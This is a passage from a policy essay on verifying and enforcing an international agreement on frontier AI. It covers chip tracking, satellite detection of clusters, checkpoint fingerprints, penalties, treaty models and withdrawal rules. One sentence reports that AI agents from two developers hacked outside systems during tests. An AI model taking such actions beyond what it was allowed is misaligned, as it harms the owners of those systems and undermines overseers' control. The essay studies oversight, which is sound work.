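| 10,000 | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of that size | 289 days | 3 days |
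| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 79 years | 289 days |

Satellites are therefore quite well suited to enforcing a threshold of 10^26 operations. Secretly training a model that large within a year would take about 8,000 chips, which is close to the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. They would work poorly for the limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues want, because a cluster whose cooling equipment looks like a hospital's air conditioning could exceed it in a month. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, 10^24 operations will be enough to produce today's frontier abilities in two years.

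The evidence for the 10-megawatt cutoff is thin. It comes from one open-source classifier, which found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more. Electricity records would not reliably reveal such a site either, since other businesses, including 137 American cryptocurrency-mining sites, also draw heavy, steady power.

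Tracking new chips from the factory is more promising, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and only three firms make the fast memory they need. A server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server. According to Ansari, a network of several dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. Neither method finds chips that left the factory before tracking began.

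### Has a model crossed a threshold?

To check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, outsiders need to know what it could do at each stage of training, but the developer could skip an inconvenient test or hide the result. Registering the test schedule in advance would reveal any missing results. The developer could also save a copy of the model at each stage and send inspectors a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would then pick a few copies at random, check them against the fingerprints and repeat the tests.

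The same copies could help confirm how the developer trained the model. In a method called proof-of-learning, a verifier reruns short stretches of the training and checks that each saved copy leads to the next. Ansari places this among the methods that still need research.

Inspectors could also stay on site throughout. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American paper, proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Wagman (2026) objects in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that evaluators inside companies "solve the problem inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". Beijing would have little reason to believe an American examiner's report on an American company unless its own experts could check some of the work.

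A halt to training is easier to verify than a test result, because inspectors can cut the power to a cluster and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. But a shutdown also stops any permitted work on the same chips, and to avoid that, inspectors would need a way to tell such work from training.

### Incidents that a developer keeps quiet

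Most of the evidence of a concealed incident is in the company's logs and in the memories of its staff. Satellites and power meters can't detect such an incident. Victims might, but they often don't know that an AI model was responsible.

Random checks of the logs would find few serious incidents. Suppose there were four among 141,000 transcripts, about as many transcripts as Anthropic first searched. An auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of the four, and would have to read more than 22,000 for an even chance. It would be more efficient to test the company's own search by planting a staged incident in the logs and checking whether the company found it and reported it on time. If the company failed, its clean record would be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred.

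Whistleblowers matter more for verification and enforcement than for any other element of the agreement. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for them. California and the EU already protect some employees who report AI safety problems to the authorities. Neither law would protect an engineer in Shenzhen who told an international body about a stolen model, and an engineer in Seattle might not be protected either. Both might be prosecuted for revealing state or trade secrets. A treaty would have to require its parties to exempt confidential reports to its technical body from secrecy laws, though authoritarian governments could agree to this and then ignore it.

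### The tested model and the one in use

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

A developer could also submit a cautious version of its model for testing and sell a different one. Inspectors with access to the company's servers could expose the switch by comparing the fingerprint of the weights there with that of the tested weights. Without that access, they could buy the product as ordinary customers and repeat some of the tests.

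It is harder to repeat a dangerous test without giving anyone the weights or the questions. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed record of what ran, but Ansari found that this did not yet work across the many chips a frontier model needs. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where sensitive checks could run without either seeing the other's secrets, but no such centre exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) finds that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

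### How much doubt is tolerable

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the negotiations over a nuclear test ban to show that "adequate" verification is a political choice about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, and neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

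Daley worries most that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Data that shows a training run stayed below a threshold can also show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears spying will release less data. Its rival then has more doubts and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Advances in AI speed up this cycle because they let analysts extract more from the same data. Daley proposes designing each check to reveal as little as possible beyond whether the country complied, and letting the inspected side see what inspectors collected and kept. He does not claim that this would work against a hostile state.

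Staffing is another obstacle. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would probably have to borrow staff from national institutes or pay salaries that other UN officials would resent.

### Routes to consequences

The most direct route is **national law**. Each party writes the common rules into its own statutes, and its regulators and courts punish companies that break them. An international body then only has to check whether each country supervises its developers properly. Aviation works this way, and the US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses how well other governments oversee their airlines. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add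 any until the rating recovered in September 2023. An AI agreement could similarly let parties stop accepting test results from a country whose institute had failed a review.

Strategic Foresight Group's demand-side governance relies on restricting **market access**, which works best for a bloc as large as the EU. A small country that banned a leading model would probably suffer more than the developer.

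**Export controls** could reach further, because a developer without chips can't train anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting a state import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation. Belfield notes that the equipment covered by nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers per item, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The import condition would give countries such as the Emirates or India a strong incentive to seek certification. It would put no pressure on the United States, which controls much of the supply. China already faces American restrictions, so threatening more would have little effect, though offering to ease them might have more. Export controls also have to cover rented chips, which a buyer can use from abroad over the internet. The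 US Commerce Department has issued an interim rule on such remote access, according to CNAS's *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026).

Governments can also use **procurement**, by making compliance a condition of AI contracts, which would need no treaty. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work, without rules equivalent to those for new weapons. Such sums are small compared with what developers spend, but public contracts also bring prestige, and losing one for safety reasons would worry other customers.

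**Liability** makes developers pay for the damage itself. According to the same proposal, legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons may shield AI companies from some claims. A foreign bank that wins damages at home may also have to bring a new case in California to collect them, so an agreement would have to require parties to enforce one another's judgments.

### Penalties and investigations so far

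Europe has the strongest penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

New York's maximum penalty from January 2027 will be $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That would pay for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's computing, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's spending last summer. Illinois relies more on inspection and will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in an American state law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

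A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

If a developer would save $100 million by skipping a month of tests, and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. Europe's maximum fine for a large company is above that amount, but New York's is 400 times too small. Small fines still have some effect because companies also care about their reputations and their staff. But improving detection is often a cheaper way to deter violations than raising fines, which is an argument for the Illinois audits.

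The European powers may soon face their first real test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as this month into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents hacked outside systems during tests, according to Reuters. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, as The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the regulator with the largest fines cannot impose them for the most serious known failures of 2026, and a treaty that copied the exemption would also fail to cover such tests.

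The United States has shown that a government can act much faster without any such procedure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The shutdown cut off users in countries that had no say in it. Rasser calls for intermediate steps. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that consequences should not depend on "political whims" and recommends that Congress direct named agencies to impose penalties.

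### Inspectors, chip suppliers or a committee

Several proposals copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Belfield's version would start from the existing network of AI institutes. It would police members and help them use AI, and would later add data-centre audits. *Article III* of the draft treaty against superintelligence would create a full agency from the outset, with a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. By contrast, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would oblige states only to negotiate in good faith about creating an enforcement body.

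*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* points out that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside the national nuclear authorities, which is a somewhat encouraging precedent. But China, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency limited to sites that the United States and China volunteered would learn little about the programmes that worry each of them most. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors visited the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. States later agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state can decide whether to join.

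The IAEA also can't punish anyone. Its board reports a serious breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The United States and China are both permanent members, so if an AI agency had the same arrangement, either country could veto sanctions against itself.

Belfield's chip agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states that give up nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology. His agreement avoids the veto because exporters can stop selling. But the NPT lets five states keep their weapons. If an AI version let two states keep frontier AI while everyone else submitted to inspection, the countries whose support Palacio wants would see it as the kind of exclusive club she rules out.

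The compliance committee of the Paris climate agreement cannot penalise states, so they can easily accept its oversight and then ignore it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone takes a middle course, and its committee begins with advice and money. If a state still fails to comply, the parties can issue a caution and then suspend some of its rights under the treaty. Russia admitted in the 1990s that it could not meet its deadlines. The other parties restricted its trade in the banned chemicals while foreign funds helped to close the factories that made them, and production ended in 2000.

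| Design | Who checks | Response to a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | International inspectors | Report to the Security Council | American and Chinese vetoes |
| NPT-style chip agreement | Agency and exporters | No more chips | Little hold over states that control or make their own |
| Climate-style committee | Experts who read reports | Advice | Nobody has to follow it |
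| Ozone-style committee | Experts who read reports | Help, then a caution, then lost privileges | Relies on national data |

For the four elements, the ozone model is the best starting point, because most breaches would be late reports, weak regulators and badly run tests, which call for help before punishment. The committee would learn of a secret training run too late from a national report, so it would need inspectors and a separate, rapid procedure for such cases. Daley suggests responding first with stronger inspections, then by suspending reciprocal market access.

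### Ways out

A state that objects to a penalty can leave the agreement. In his study of agreements to limit frontier AI, Finke reviews the exit rules of eight treaty regimes and finds that none specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The rules mostly cover withdrawal by a single state before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | Reason required? | Notice | Who has left |
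|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea, in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Extraordinary events | 12 months | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement | No | 12 months | United States, twice |

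(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X sets three.)

Having to give a reason did not stop North Korea or the United States from withdrawing, but it gave other governments something to dispute, and many still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal. The agreement could also omit a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty without one, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. But states that expect to change their minds about AI might then refuse to join, or break the rules instead of leaving.

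Finke recommends allowing withdrawal only for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

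The scenario protects a state that wants to leave better than it protects those that stay. If the United States or China left, it would already have its data centres, and with 100,000 chips it could reach 10^26 FLOP within a month of the notice period ending. The four months' notice would be useful only if monitoring continued throughout and the other parties had agreed in advance how to respond. Negotiators could also borrow from the debate over North Korea, which made weapons material in a reactor it had built for supposedly civilian purposes, and keep chips that a state imported because it was a member under inspection after it left. The state should also still have to report incidents that happened before it left.

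Finke's agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing its limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An expiry date makes signing easier, but developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last year preparing to race.

### Does strong enforcement drive states away?

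Critics usually object that states will refuse to join an AI agreement with real penalties, and that one without them will change nothing. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol supports the first claim. The protocol required a country that missed its emissions target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Canada was far above its target and announced its withdrawal in December 2011, a year before the first period ended. Its environment minister said complying would have cost about $14 billion.

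Kyoto penalised only its members, so a struggling member was better off leaving. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, penalised countries that stayed out. From 1990, its parties banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later exports to them as well. Every country eventually joined. It surely helped that substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be affordable, whereas frontier AI has no substitute that a government would accept.

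Sanctions against outsiders can also backfire when the target is large enough. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes how American export controls made Beijing more determined to produce its own chips. Treaty sanctions that had the same effect would gradually destroy the leverage that makes a chip agreement attractive. The threat of sanctions works better on countries that could not make their own chips, and it would work better on China if joining the agreement also brought benefits.

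Whether weak enforcement changes anything depends on what each state wants. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. An invented example shows what that requires. Give each state 4 points if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state that races alone gets 3, because its lead comes with a serious risk of disaster. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is better when:

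4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

That is true when p is above two-thirds. The agreement then needs no penalty, only enough monitoring to make each side fairly confident that the other will hold back. But if racing alone is worth 5 points, each side does better by racing, however good the monitoring. Even if everyone else complied, the agreement would need a penalty that reduced a cheat's payoff by more than 1 point on average.

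The disagreement is therefore mostly about the value of winning. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its owner too, so racing alone is worth little. Daley points out that a large enough lead might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, and the leader would then have no reason to accept monitoring. Officials in both capitals probably hold both views, and the balance between the views may shift with each new model.

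Some restraint needs no enforcement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a case in which the two countries negotiated when and how to announce a limit on the role of AI, but not whether to follow it, because each already thought the limit wise. Warnings about stolen weights or runaway agents could also work without enforcement, since the sender loses little and may need a warning in return. Halting a leading model is a real sacrifice, so a promise to do it would be hard to believe without inspectors.

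States may also come to accept measures they now refuse. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have to use whatever verification methods already worked. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing such methods before they went into the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States and China to start similar preparations in their current talks.
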